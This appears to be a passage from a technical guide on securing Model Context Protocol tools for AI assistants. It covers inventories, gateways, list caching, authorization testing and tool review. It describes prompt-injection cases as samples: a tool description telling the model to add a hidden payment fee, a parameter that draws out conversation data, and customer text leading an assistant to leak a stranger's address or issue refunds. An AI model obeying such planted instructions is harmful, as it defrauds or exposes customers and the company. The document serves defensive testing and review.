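Pinning doesn't work on a remote server, because the supplier decides which code runs there. Even a local package may call a remote service that changes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly sent the same test inputs to 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently although the servers' versions were pinned, three of them after the researchers reinstalled the same versions. The changes weren't necessarily harmful, but a reviewer who relied on the version number would have missed them.

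### A build check for the company's own tools

For tools in its own code, a company can make the build fail if someone adds or changes a tool without updating the inventory:

```python
def test_tools_match_inventory():
    for tool in all_callable_tools():
        entry = inventory.get(tool["name"])
        assert entry, f"{tool['name']} is not in the inventory"
        assert entry["hash"] == fingerprint(tool), f"{tool['name']} has changed"
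```

`all_callable_tools` has to return every function the host can run, including those it never lists for the model. In the invented product, a test that checked only the tools shown to a supervisor would pass even if a developer had added a dangerous tool for administrators.

GitHub has a similar check, documented on pkg.go.dev, that compares each tool's schema with a saved copy. In GitHub's automated builds, the check fails if the copy is missing or different. A developer can update the copy by changing one setting, so the check alone doesn't ensure that anybody reviews the tool. But the update is visible in a file, and the company can require a security reviewer to approve changes to it.

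A build check can miss tools that the product creates as it runs, tools on remote servers and anything that employees connect on their own computers. It also won't detect a developer removing the refund limit from the code of `issue_refund` without changing its definition. To cover that case, the company can require the same approval for the files that contain the tools' functions.

### Approved registries and gateways

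An approved registry lists the tools that agents may use, and denial by default blocks everything else. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* recommends recording each tool's approved version, permissions, data classification, review date and expiry date. When a review expires, an automated process removes the tool until someone reviews it again, which limits how long a forgotten tool can stay in use.

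AWS warns against keeping the registry as a document that agents can bypass. A company can enforce the registry with a gateway, a program that all tool calls must pass through, but a gateway doesn't necessarily deny anything by default. In AWS's product, any agent that can reach the gateway can use a newly added tool immediately, unless the company adds a separate policy that restricts it.

Metere's software uses a stricter gate. For each server, the company writes a closed list of permitted tools. When the model requests a tool, the host looks for its exact name on that list and, if the name isn't there, refuses the call before sending anything. If a server later adds a `delete_everything` tool, the host blocks calls to it even if the model sees the tool and tries to use it.

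Metere tested the gate with 27,025 different tool names that a language model had generated to get past it, using tricks such as extra spaces and lookalike letters, and the gate denied them all. This is a useful check for programming mistakes, but the large number adds little because an exact comparison should reject any name that isn't on the list. Metere also says that the gate doesn't detect later changes to an approved tool. To detect those, the company would also have to compare definition hashes at the gateway.

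A gateway that checks only names will also allow every action behind a general-purpose tool such as `invoke_tool` once the company approves that tool. The gateway has no effect on calls that don't pass through it, which usually include calls to functions in the host's own code and to local servers on employees' computers.

For employees' coding assistants, AWS suggests publishing a list of approved servers that each program downloads when it starts and typically again every 24 hours. An employee could therefore keep using a server for up to a day after the company removes it from the list. The list also works only in programs that support it.

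If a company starts blocking unlisted tools by default in an existing product, it may break workflows that depend on them. It can first have the gateway log calls to unlisted tools without blocking them, and add the missing tools to the inventory. This is the same comparison as the log check, but the gateway can start blocking once no new unlisted tools appear.

### When only the code changes

None of these controls detects a change to a remote server's code if its definitions stay the same. The names, descriptions, schemas and address are all unchanged, so the hashes match and the gateway allows the calls.

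Chen and colleagues propose testing a tool's behavior. When the company approves the tool, it records the tool's responses to a set of test inputs. Later, it secretly resends a random selection of those inputs and compares the new responses with the recorded ones, ignoring details such as timestamps that are expected to change. If the responses differ too much, the host refuses to use the tool.

This method catches a change only if the test inputs trigger it and the response shows it. In one of the researchers' experiments, two altered tools passed every time because none of the stored inputs led to a different response. The method would probably have missed the change to `postmark-mcp` too, since a tool can send a hidden copy of an email and still report success. Testing is also awkward for tools that do more than read data. For example, a weekly test of a refund tool would issue real refunds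 unless the company used a test account.

A company that can't accept this risk can run its own copy of the server from code it has reviewed. If the supplier doesn't allow that, the company can at least limit what the server's credentials permit and what data the model sends to it.

### Cached lists and the wrong user

The controls that compare definitions depend on getting a current list, and MCP lets clients and gateways reuse old ones. Since July 2026, a server's reply to `tools/list` has had to include two fields that control this:

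```json
{
  "tools": [ ... ],
  "ttlMs": 300000,
  "cacheScope": "private"
}
```

The first, `ttlMs`, is the suggested number of milliseconds for which the client can treat the list as fresh. Here, the client can reuse it for five minutes. A value of 0 means that the list is immediately out of date. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls the value a hint and allows the server to change its tools sooner. A client can open a connection with `subscriptions/listen` and request a message whenever the list changes. Such a message makes the saved list out of date, even if `ttlMs` has not run out.

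A long `ttlMs` can delay the discovery of a new or changed tool. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that introduced both fields, calls this risk minimal because clients can ignore the hint. A program that checks for drift should ignore it and request a new list every time, starting from the first page. Each page of a long list has its own lifetime, so combining an old page with a new one can duplicate some tools and leave out others.

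The second field, `cacheScope`, controls who can receive the saved list. If it is "private", a gateway may reuse the list only for requests with the same authorization, so a different access token needs a separate copy. If it is "public", the gateway may give the list to anyone, even if the server required a login to produce it.

Suppose the developer of the invented case server, which offers `update_case` only to people with permission to change cases, marks the list "public" and sets `ttlMs` to one hour:

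1. A supervisor opens the assistant, and the gateway requests the list with the supervisor's token.
2. The server returns `search_cases` and `update_case`, and the gateway saves the reply.
3. Ten minutes later, a trainee who may only read cases opens the assistant.
4. The gateway sends the trainee's host the saved list, which includes `update_case`.

The trainee's model can now try to change a case. If the server checks permissions on every call, the attempt fails, and the only harm is that the tool's definition was revealed. If the developer relied on hiding the tool instead, the trainee can change cases. The Model Context Protocol therefore forbids servers from relying on `cacheScope` alone to prevent unauthorized access.

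If the trainee had opened the assistant first, the supervisor would have received the shorter list, without `update_case`.

Developers who use the official software kits for Python or PHP have to choose "public" themselves. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, from the Python documentation, lists the defaults as 0 and "private", which the PHP kit shares. But the example in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* page for PHP makes the tool list public for an hour. The page warns developers to do this only when the results are the same for every caller, but someone in a hurry might copy the code and overlook the warning.

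The proposal is inconsistent about a missing `cacheScope` field. McCaffrey made the field required because there was "no safe default for older servers", yet a comment in the proposal's code says a missing value means "public". A company that writes its own gateway should treat a missing value as "private".

A team can check its existing captures for wrongly marked lists. If a server returned different tools for two tokens and marked either list "public", the marking is wrong unless the server's tools changed between the two requests. The team should then request the list through the gateway, first as a supervisor and immediately afterward as a trainee, and compare both replies with the server's direct replies.

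## Testing who can call each tool

Even with a complete and current inventory, the team still has to find out who can run each tool by comparing three sets of tools in each context: those the host lists for the model, those that will run if called, and those that company policy permits.

| Listed | Callable | Permitted | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The tool works as intended |
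| No | Yes | Yes | Nobody has too much access, but a review of tool lists will miss the tool |
| Yes | Yes | No | An access-control fault |
| No | Yes | No | An access-control fault that a review of lists will also miss |
| Yes | No | No | The refusal works, though the model may waste calls on the tool |
| Yes or no | No | Yes | A broken feature |
| No | No | No | The tool is correctly out of reach |

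The refund tool that ordinary support staff could run but not see belongs in the fourth row. The tool list looks the same for the fourth and last rows, so the team has to call the tool to find out which row applies.

### Why hiding a tool doesn't protect it

Hiding a tool from a model doesn't change the code that runs calls, and the model can still produce the tool's name without being given it. TianPan.co's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool* (2026) describes an agent whose host fetched the tool list only once, at the start of a session. The server later gained a tool, the model guessed its name, and the server ran it. The host was designed as if the list limited what the agent was authorized to call, but the server provided it only as a snapshot of the available tools.

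Web developers have made the same mistake for years by trusting the client to restrict what users can do. *API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization* describes APIs that rely on the client to call only the functions suited to its user. Attackers work out which administrator functions exist and call them directly. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* allows client-side checks as a convenience for users but says they must never decide access. For a tool server, the whole host is client-side, including the filter that builds the model's list of tools.

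A rule that limits a tool to one screen, such as allowing `issue_refund` only on the case-closing screen, depends on what the browser reports, which the user can change. The team should restate the rule as a condition the server can check in its own records, for example that the case is ready to close and belongs to this supervisor. If no such condition exists, the screen limit is only a convenience, and a call from another screen may succeed without breaking any rule.

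### Writing down who should have access

OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* recommends an authorization matrix, a table showing which roles may use each feature, sometimes with a third dimension for data. In a matrix for tools, each row is a tool, each column is a role, and each cell lists the records on which the role may use the tool.

The tool's owner should fill in the cells from the business rules. If the team copies them from captured tool lists, the matrix will repeat any mistake in those lists, and the tests will not detect it. If nobody can explain why a role needs a tool, the owner should enter "none". OWASP calls this "deny by default".

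The team then needs test accounts. In *Authorization Testing*, the security company AppSec Labs says it asks clients for one account per role, including the lowest, and a newly registered account if people can sign up by themselves. It also asks for at least two accounts with the same privileges but different owners or tenants (separate customer organizations on the same system), so that testers can check whether one customer can reach another's records. If a client can't supply an account for some role, AppSec Labs reports that part of the matrix as untested.

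### Calling tools without the model

The team should call each tool directly. A refusal in the chat window is weak evidence that the user can't call the tool. The model may have refused only because of its instructions or because it lacked information about the tool, and a differently worded request might succeed.

For a tool server, a short script can send the call with a test account's token. This invented request checks whether a trainee, who may only read cases, can change one. It leaves out the version details that the body must also carry:

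```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <trainee's token>
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: update_case

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "update_case",
            "arguments": {"case_id": "TEST-501", "status": "closed"}}}
```

The tool's name appears in both a header and the body of a call. Gateways can use the header to decide whether to let a call through, so a mismatch could be dangerous. A tester can check for this by putting the harmless `search_cases` in the header and leaving `update_case` in the body. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), servers reject a request whose headers and body don't match, but a server with a bug might run the tool named in the body.

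A function in the host's own code has no address to send a request to. Here the team can replace the model with a stand-in that always requests one chosen call:

```python
def call_as(user, tool, arguments):
    model = ScriptedModel(tool, arguments)
    return Host(model=model).reply(user, "test message")
```

The product's real code then handles everything after the request, so the test shows what an attacker with full control of the model could do. If a web page registers the tool, the team should test the endpoint that the page's script calls, because users can change anything that runs in their own browser.

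Y-Security's *API Broken Function Level Authorization* (2026) describes the equivalent test for an ordinary API. The tester logs in as a regular user and sends a request to an administrator's function for deleting users, then tries other HTTP methods. A tool's closest equivalent to an HTTP method is often an "action" parameter, so the team should test each action separately.

### Repeating the calls in the wrong conditions

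A tool that refuses the wrong role may still accept the wrong record or an outdated permission. The team should therefore repeat the calls with one condition changed at a time:

| Condition | Example from the invented product | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong screen | A supervisor calls `issue_refund` from the order-search screen | Refusal if the case isn't ready to close |
| Wrong stage | A support agent calls `send_survey` on a case in dispute | Refusal |
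| Another customer's record | A customer calls `look_up_order` with a stranger's order number | Refusal, with no details of the order |
| Revoked access | A former supervisor repeats a call with the same token | Refusal, within a delay the company accepts |
| No login | Someone calls any tool without a token | Refusal, unless the tool is public |

For the stage test, the request should falsely state that the case is at the right stage. A server that reads the stage from the case record will still refuse it.

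OWASP's *Testing for Bypassing Authorization Schema (OTG-AUTHZ-002)* includes trying to use every function without logging in, even functions that normally appear only after login. This test is quick to run, and if it succeeds, the flaw is usually serious.

A revocation test can easily miss the delay between removing a user's role and ending their access. Some systems write the role into the access token, so a demoted supervisor keeps the old role until the token expires. The team should open a conversation as a supervisor, call a tool that only supervisors can use, remove the role, and immediately start repeating the call until it fails. The inventory should record the delay, because an hour may be acceptable for searching orders but not for exporting the whole customer database.

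### Recording which layer refused

A call can fail at several points, and the team should record which one stopped it. Suppose the host runs every refund call, and only the payment endpoint rejects unauthorized ones. If a developer later switches the tool to a service account that the endpoint accepts, nothing will block unauthorized refunds.

For MCP servers, the reply gives a first indication:

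| Reply | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Status 401 | The token is missing, invalid or expired |
| Status 403 | The token is valid but lacks a scope or permission |
| "Unknown tool" | The server has no such tool, or is hiding it from this caller |
| A result marked `isError: true` | The tool's function started and something in it, or behind it, failed |

The first two meanings come from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), and the last two come mostly from the specification's rules for tools. A reply can be misleading, so the team should confirm the reason in the host, server and endpoint logs.

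The tester should also repeat each refused call, with the same arguments, from an account that is allowed to make it, and check that it succeeds. Otherwise, a trainee's call may have failed because the tester misspelled an argument rather than because the trainee lacked permission.

OWASP publishes a sample script that runs through a matrix with one test for each role. It counts status 200 as access and 403 as refusal, and reports any other code as an error. The script ignores the content of the reply, but MCP reports a failure inside a tool as an ordinary result, normally with status 200. The script would therefore count a refund refused by the payment system as successful. A script for testing tools has to read the result and, if the tool changes something, check the data afterward.

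### Thirty cells and two faults

This invented extract covers 6 tools and 5 roles. Each cell shows the policy, then the test result. "Own" means the caller's own orders or cases, and "any" means any record in the caller's company. The developers have since added a role check to the host code that runs tool calls, which fixed the refund tool.

| Tool | Customer | Trainee | Support agent | Supervisor | Administrator |
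|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `look_up_order` | **own / any** | any / any | any / any | any / any | any / any |
| `add_note` | own / own | any / any | any / any | any / any | any / any |
| `assign_case` | none / none | none / none | none / none | any / any | any / any |
| `issue_refund` | none / none | none / none | none / none | own / own | none / none |
| `search_audit_log` | none / none | none / none | none / none | any / any | any / any |
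| `export_customers` | **none / any** | **none / any** | **none / any** | **none / any** | any / any |

Five cells are wrong, but there are only two faults. In the last row, every role can export the customer database. When a whole row fails, the rule is more likely to be missing than wrong, and the new role check confirms this:

```python
def may_run(user, tool):
    allowed = ROLES_BY_TOOL.get(tool)
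    return allowed is None or user.role in allowed
```

If a tool isn't in the table of roles, the function returns `True` for everyone. The developers had added `export_customers` behind the `bulk_export` flag as an experiment and never entered it in the table. The flag was off for the test accounts, so the host didn't list the tool for any of them, but it still ran the tool for all of them. OWASP says that most authorization problems arise this way, when a release adds or changes a feature and nobody works out the effect on permissions.

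To fix this, the developers can make the function refuse any tool that isn't in the table. They should then run the whole matrix again, because the stricter check will also block harmless tools that nobody had added to the table.

The other fault is in the first row. The role check works there, since customers may use `look_up_order`. But the function sends the order number to the database under a service account, and no code checks that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation. `add_note` passes the same test because it uses the customer's own token, so the case system can reject the request.

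The function should look up the order by both its number and the customer's ID, and take that ID from the login session. If the model supplied the customer's ID as an argument, an attacker could change both values. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* gives the same advice for APIs. It also recommends random IDs that are hard to guess, but OWASP warns that these are generally not enough by themselves.

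A first pass of 30 calls, each using a record that the caller would normally work with, found only the export fault. The order fault appeared when the team repeated the calls for the three "own" cells with someone else's record. Each of the 16 cells where policy allows some access also needs a call with data from a second company, which brings the total to 49 calls. For the export and the audit log, which don't take a record number, the team checks that the output contains only data from the caller's company.

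### The same faults in OWASP's API list

OWASP's 2023 list of API risks includes both faults. The export fault is broken function-level authorization (API5), in which a caller can use a function that their role shouldn't allow. The order fault is broken object-level authorization (API1), in which a caller is allowed to use the function but can apply it to a record they shouldn't have access to. Y-Security's *API Broken Object Level Authorization* (2026) describes an attacker who changes an identifier in a request to reach a record without permission.

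A complete specification wouldn't have revealed the order fault. *OpenAPI Specification Extended Security Scheme* (2022) points out that the security part of the OpenAPI format cannot express rules about individual objects. Tool definitions can't express such rules either.

NVISO's *Integrating Abuse Case Scenarios to Improve Authorization Testing* (2025) reports that penetration testers often get accounts for several roles but concentrate on technical flaws such as SQL injection, and tend to overlook access-control faults, which are complex and take manual work to find. A script can do the repetitive part of that work once somebody has written the matrix, but a person has to decide what a supervisor, for example, should be allowed to do.

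### Testing tools that change data

The calls in the matrix that should be refused are the most dangerous, because a tester who expects a refusal may be careless about the arguments. If a fault in the tool lets the call through, it will delete the record or pay the refund. The team should therefore prepare every call as though it will succeed.

The safest place to run these tests is a copy of the product with invented customers, a payment system in test mode and a mail server that stores messages without sending them. The copy must use the same permission settings as the live product, or the results won't apply there. Test systems often differ by giving every developer administrator rights.

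Each destructive call should use its own record, created just before the call. If two tests share an order, the first may refund it, and the second will fail for a reason unrelated to permissions. A unique marker in each call, such as `TEST-501`, helps the team find the call's effects in the payment log or the outgoing mail.

Some tools offer a dry run that reports what would happen without doing it. This is useful only if the dry run includes the permission checks. A function that begins with `if dry_run: return "ok"` would approve every role. It's better to replace only the last step, such as the request to the bank, with code that records the request, so that the permission checks still run.

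If the team has to test the live product, it should get the owner's agreement, use accounts and records it created itself, and have a way to undo each change. It should leave out tools whose effects nobody can undo or contain, such as one that emails every customer. The team can mark those cells as untested in the matrix.

### Identity faults in assistants

The order fault came from a shared service account, a common problem when software acts for many people. The team can look for similar faults by making the same call from two accounts and comparing the identities the endpoint logged. If both appear as `assistant-service`, the tool has to check ownership itself. The Agentic AI Foundation advises server developers to check ownership against the caller's identity on every call. It also recommends limiting the server's own token to what its tools need, and cites as an example a GitHub setup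 in which the MCP server can only read and a separate job with its own permissions makes changes.

Using the user's token avoids this problem but can create another if a server passes the token on. A token is normally meant for one service. If a tool server accepts tokens meant for a calendar service, anyone who runs that service or steals its tokens can use the tools as its users. MCP requires servers that support its authorization rules to check that each token was "issued specifically for them", and forbids them to accept or forward any other. A server needs a separate token to call another service for the user. The team can test this by sending the server a valid token for a different service, which should produce a 401. It can also compare the token that arrives at the other service's endpoint with the one the host sent to the server, since the two should differ.

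A related fault affects servers that stand between MCP clients and another company's service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) describes an attacker who gains access to that service as the user, without the user's explicit approval. To prevent this, the server must record which clients each user has approved and check that record before sending the user to the other company's login. A tester can connect a second, unfamiliar client to an account whose user has already approved one. If no new approval request appears, the check is probably missing.

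Software can also treat an identifier as proof of access. ServiceNow's connections, for example, accepted an email address as proof of who was writing. This risk has grown with MCP because servers now give the model an identifier, called a handle, for things such as a shopping basket or an open browser. Handles end up in chat logs and in the prompts of helper agents, where other people may see them. The specification calls a handle "a name, not a capability", so a server with logins should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle.

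The older session IDs had the same weakness. Alexander reports that the session manager in MCP's official Python kit used the session ID alone to find a session. It didn't check whether the user sending the ID had created the session, so any other logged-in user with a leaked ID could take it over. A tester can check for this weakness by creating a basket as one user and trying to add an item to it as another. On a server without logins, anyone who holds the handle has access, so Alexander recommends giving handles at least 128 bits of secure randomness and a limited lifetime.

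### MCP's authorization rules from launch to July 2026

The protocol launched in November 2024 without authorization rules. Model Context Protocol (2025) published the first in March 2025, and later releases added to them:

| Release | Main additions |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Optional rules for HTTP servers, based on OAuth 2.1, with a token on every request |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want a token |
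| November 2025 | Discovery through OpenID Connect, a login standard, and gradual requests for more scopes |
| July 2026 | Clients check which authorization server answered them and keep credentials for each one separate |

The issuer check added in July 2026 prevents a mix-up in which a client that deals with many servers sends a login code to the wrong one. The final rules still let the client proceed if the authorization server doesn't identify itself in its response and hasn't declared that it will, although WorkOS's *The biggest MCP spec update ships July 28* (2026) says that issuer verification is now required. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also marks the older automatic method for registering clients as deprecated, though it still works.

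WorkOS (2026) wrote in September that many implementations still omit two requirements from the June 2025 specification: naming the intended server when requesting a token, and checking on the server that the token was meant for it. WorkOS sells login software, so it may have an interest in reporting these omissions, but both are easy to test for.

The whole framework is still optional, and it covers only servers reached over HTTP. Local servers should take credentials from their environment, such as a key in a settings file. Anyone who can make the local server run a tool then acts with that key.

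MCP requires "proper access controls" but doesn't define them, so even a server that follows every rule has to decide for itself which user may call which tool on which record. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* explains that a valid token may allow `tools/call` in general, but somebody must still decide whether this person may call `delete_customer` now. Its publisher, Permit.io, which sells software that makes such decisions, suggests making them at a gateway and treating checks in the tool server as optional. This works for rules about roles and tool names. But a gateway usually lacks data on who owns order A-20417, so leaving out the server's own check could bring back the fault in `look_up_order`.

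Scopes can also make a tool look safer than it is. When a token lacks a scope, the server can reply with a 403 that names the missing one, and the client can ask the user to approve it and then retry. A tester who stops at the 403 would record a refusal, even if the authorization server lets a trainee approve `cases:write` for themselves and then change cases. The team should attempt the approval and retry with a low-privilege account to see whether the authorization server refuses.

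Under MCP, a client that asks for a new scope should also request its earlier ones again. This avoids repeated approvals, but a token that starts with read permission may gradually gain every scope its user has ever needed. OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, still a beta, lists "Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep" as a separate risk. The team should run the matrix with tokens from both a new account and one that has been in use for months.

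### Whether tool lists should differ by user

Developers disagree about what a server should show a user who can't use all of its tools. In a discussion on the MCP project's GitHub page, *Can tools/list surface scope requirements to reduce runtime 403s?*, the person who raised the question gives the example of a server with 150 tools and a user who can use only 40. Listing the other 110 causes the usual problems of a long list, and with so many tools unavailable to the user, refusals become normal.

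One solution is to filter the list by user. The other is to show every tool with the permissions it needs, and refuse calls the user isn't permitted to make. A developer who replied in the discussion prefers a version of the second, arguing that a fully filtered list hides information clients need for planning and makes problems harder for operators to diagnose. If a tool is missing, for example, an operator can't tell from the list whether the server has lost it or the user lacks permission.

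The July 2026 specification permits either approach. It has no standard field for a tool's required scopes, so a server that lists every tool has to put the scopes in the description or let the client learn them from refused calls.

Existing products use both approaches. Kindo's *MCP API scoping* describes a tool list that depends on which accounts the user has connected or shares with colleagues, though Kindo still checks access to the requested resource on each call. Apollo GraphQL's *Authorization with Apollo MCP Server* describes how developers can require extra scopes for individual operations. A client with a limited token can call ordinary operations, and when it tries a sensitive one, such as deleting a user, the server prompts it to get more permissions.

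Either design needs the same check on every call, so the choice between them matters less for security than it may seem. A filtered list helps the model choose a tool, but it slows audits, and developers may rely on the filter instead of the check.

Filtering by the token's current scopes also keeps users from being asked to approve a missing scope, because the model never tries to call a tool it can't see. It's probably better to filter by the access the user could obtain. Suppose that, of the 40 tools in the example, the user can call 25 immediately and 15 after approving another scope. The server should list all 40, mark the 15 that need approval, and leave out the 110 that the user's role can never have. Security staff can have a separate, unfiltered list, which would also solve the operators' problem.

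## Reviewing what each tool does, alone and with others

A tool that blocks every unauthorized caller can still cause harm when an authorized person uses it. It may return more data than its user needs, or a customer's message may lead the model to call it. To find such problems, someone has to read each tool's code. Few teams have time to study 90 functions closely, so they must choose which to read first.

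### Which tools to review first

A first ranking needs answers to four questions. What can the tool change? What can it reveal? Can anyone undo the action? And who can influence the model when it calls the tool? The last question includes anyone whose text the model may have read by then. These are the answers for four of the invented product's tools, assuming an attacker controls the call:

| Tool | Can change | Can reveal | Can anyone undo it? | Who can influence the call |
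|---|---|---|---|---|
| `export_customers` | Nothing | Every customer's contact details | No | Administrators, and perhaps customers |
| `issue_refund` | Pays back up to the price of an order | Very little | Sometimes, if the customer returns the money | Supervisors, and the customer whose case is open |
| `add_note` | Adds text to a case | Nothing by itself | Yes | Staff and customers |
| `get_rates` | Nothing | A parcel's destination, to the supplier | No | Staff and customers |

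It's better to rank the tools by the worst thing each can do, then adjust the order according to who can influence the call. Adding up points for each column could be misleading. For example, `export_customers` would get no points for changes, although it can leak the whole customer database.

After the adjustment, `export_customers` should go first, followed by `issue_refund`, `add_note` and `get_rates`. Only administrators may export customers, but the host offers the export tool on every screen when the `bulk_export` flag is on. An administrator who asks the assistant to summarize a complaint therefore has the export tool in the same session, and the complaint could trigger it. If the developers limited exports to a separate assistant that never reads customers' text, `issue_refund` would go first, because any customer can write a complaint that a supervisor will read.

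If the team doesn't know an answer, it should assume the worst until someone has checked.

### Comparing the code with the description

The reviewer reads the function and whatever it calls, lists its effects, and compares them with the description. Beretta and colleagues give the example of a tool presented as a secure replacement for an ordinary file reader. According to its description, it checks each path against the folders the user has allowed, but the code could skip that check. Someone who read only the description might well prefer this tool to the original.

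A tool's description needs its own review, because it can change how the model uses other tools. In another example, the code for `daily_quote` only returns an inspirational quote, but the tool's description includes an instruction for the model to add a hidden 0.5% fee to every payment it makes with a different tool.

Forceful wording alone is a poor warning sign. *1.384 herramientas MCP analizadas* (Blanco, 2026) describes a scan that flagged nine suspicious descriptions from four suppliers, including AWS and Google. All nine turned out to be harmless. One contained an instruction in capital letters that the model must call `inspect_doc_structure` first, which is ordinary usage advice. A reviewer should worry more about text that concerns unrelated tools or contains instructions to hand over the conversation or hide something from the user.

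### Narrowing the parameters

A parameter that accepts any text gives an attacker more to work with than most tools need. The reviewer can often replace it with a fixed choice:

| What the model can write now | A narrower version |
|---|---|
| Any web address | One of three named help pages |
| Any file path | The ID of an attachment to the open case |
| Any database query | The name of a prepared report and a date range |
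| Any shell command | A separate tool for each operation the task needs |

For the first row, the new schema might be:

```json
"properties": {
  "page": { "type": "string", "enum": ["returns", "shipping", "warranty"] }
}
```

The function must also check the value, because a caller who bypasses the model can ignore the schema. Some tools, such as a help site search, need free text. For these, the reviewer can limit the data the search covers.

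Optional parameters need the same attention. In an example from NSA guidance, an attacker uses a mathematics tool's `context` parameter to make it read or write files, while the tool's numbers all look valid. The guidance recommends checking each value against a schema, an expected range and the setting in which the tool will use it.

A parameter can also carry data out. Beretta and colleagues wrote a Python code formatter that had a `context` parameter and a description asking for the whole conversation. When they tried it with GitHub Copilot, the model filled the parameter with details of the user's files and computer and a list of its other tools. They warn that a name like `summary_of_environment_details` might be enough even without a description. The reviewer should ask why the function needs each parameter, since a code formatter, for example, doesn't need the conversation.

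### Checking the output and the log

The reviewer checks the output by calling the tool on a test record with every field filled in. Suppose `look_up_order` returns the whole database row, including the customer's phone number and the fraud team's notes, when the assistant needs only the items, status and delivery date. The function should list the fields to return. If it lists the fields to exclude instead, it will return any column later added to the database.

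The NSA recommends treating every output as untrusted input to the next step, and filtering it by length and keywords, among other checks. A keyword filter is easy to get around. Beretta and colleagues point out that an attacker can encode an instruction in Base64, which a model can often decode, or write it in invisible characters. Cutting unnecessary fields from a tool's output is more dependable, because an attacker can't extract data that it never returns.

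The NSA asks that logs record the exact parameters of every call, the identities involved and, where feasible, hashes of the results. OWASP's MCP Top 10 also calls for detailed logs that nobody can alter, but warns that attackers may find passwords and access tokens in protocol logs. The team should therefore remove secrets from the parameters before saving them. To test the log, a reviewer can issue a test refund and ask a colleague to work out from the log alone who requested it, for which order and amount, and who approved it.

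### Deciding whether a person must approve the call

Approval works best for calls that are rare and that are hard or impossible to undo. If the assistant asks about every small action, people will probably approve without reading.

In the invented product, the team might require a supervisor's approval for refunds above €50. An attacker could then write a complaint that leads the model to request ten refunds of €49, so the host also needs a daily limit on refunds made without approval. The approval window should show the order number, customer and amount, taken directly from the request and the order record. If the model wrote this summary, the text that led it to request the refund could also lead it to describe the refund incorrectly.

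### Why annotations enforce nothing

Some hosts decide whether to ask for approval by looking at a tool's annotations. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four hints that a tool's author can set:

| Hint | What the author claims | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | True |
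| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside people or systems | True |

The defaults are cautious, but hosts vary in how strictly they follow them. The protocol doesn't check hints against the code, so a server can set `readOnlyHint` to true and still delete files. When the maintainers were discussing the first version, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The final specification keeps the hints as untrusted claims and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

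An accurate hint can still mislead. `export_customers` changes nothing, so its developers could truthfully mark it as read-only. A host that skips confirmation for read-only tools would then export the customer database without asking anyone. Chrome for Developers (2026) similarly notes that a read-only tool on a web page, such as `getFavoriteProducts`, can still reveal information about the user. WebMCP has two more hints, one for tools that return untrusted content and one for tools with serious consequences. The second would suit `issue_refund`, but it is also only the developer's claim.

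The reviewer should compare the hints with the code before letting any hint lower a tool's rank, and should correct wrong hints on the company's own servers. When a company needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, MCP's maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach.

### Dangerous combinations of harmless tools

`add_note` ranked third because anyone can delete a note, but combined with `look_up_order` it could expose a stranger's address if customers can read the notes on their own cases. `look_up_order` returns the delivery instructions that customers write, and staff can use it on any order. A customer could write delivery instructions that tell the assistant to look up a stranger's order and copy the address into a note on the customer's own case. If a support agent then asks about the delivery and the model obeys, both calls pass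 the role check and the customer can read the address.

This attack needs a session that can bring in outside content, read private data, and send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Two tools were enough here because `look_up_order` does the first two. The developers could stop the attack by limiting `look_up_order` to orders in the open case, or by making the notes visible only to staff.

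Reviewing every combination by hand is impractical. The company's 90 tools make 90 × 89 ÷ 2 = 4,005 pairs and 117,480 groups of three. Labelling each tool for the three properties takes only 270 yes-or-no answers, and a script can then check each context:

```python
LABELS = ["outside_content", "private_data", "sends_or_changes"]

def has_all_three(tools):
    return all(any(tool[label] for tool in tools) for label in LABELS)
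```

The third label also covers tools that change things, because an attacker who wants a refund doesn't need to steal data. For those tools, the team should also look for contexts with only the first and third properties.

Labelling is quick if a language model suggests the labels. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, labelled 12,230 tools this way and had three people check the results. The checks took an average of 21 seconds per tool, so 90 tools would take about half an hour. Compared with the reviewers' final labels, the model found 98% of the risky properties, and 85.5% of the properties it reported were correct. The reviewers saw the model's labels before deciding, so they may have shared some of its mistakes. They also worked from descriptions, so a team should correct the labels as it reads the code.

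The script should use the tools that are callable in each context, including any the host doesn't list. It can still miss a combination in two ways:

- The host may put outside content into the conversation without a tool, for example by pasting in the complaint when a supervisor opens a case. The team should label such contexts as having the first property.
- A conversation may continue from one screen to another. If the assistant reads a complaint on one screen and gains an export tool on the next, neither context has all three properties, but the conversation does. The team should combine the tools from every screen that one conversation can pass through.

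The script will probably flag most staff contexts in a customer-support product, because answering customers' questions about their orders requires all three properties. The team can use the earlier ranking to decide which combinations to break up first.

### How often these combinations occur

Zhao and colleagues collected their tools from 1,360 public servers. Based on their descriptions, 5,666 tools appeared to have at least one of the three properties, and the researchers confirmed 1,062 of these by running them. The other 4,604 aren't necessarily safe, because many servers needed accounts or software that the researchers couldn't easily set up. Of the 1,062 confirmed tools, 1,043 had just one property, and only two had all three. Reviewing tools one at a time would therefore miss most of the ways to assemble this attack.

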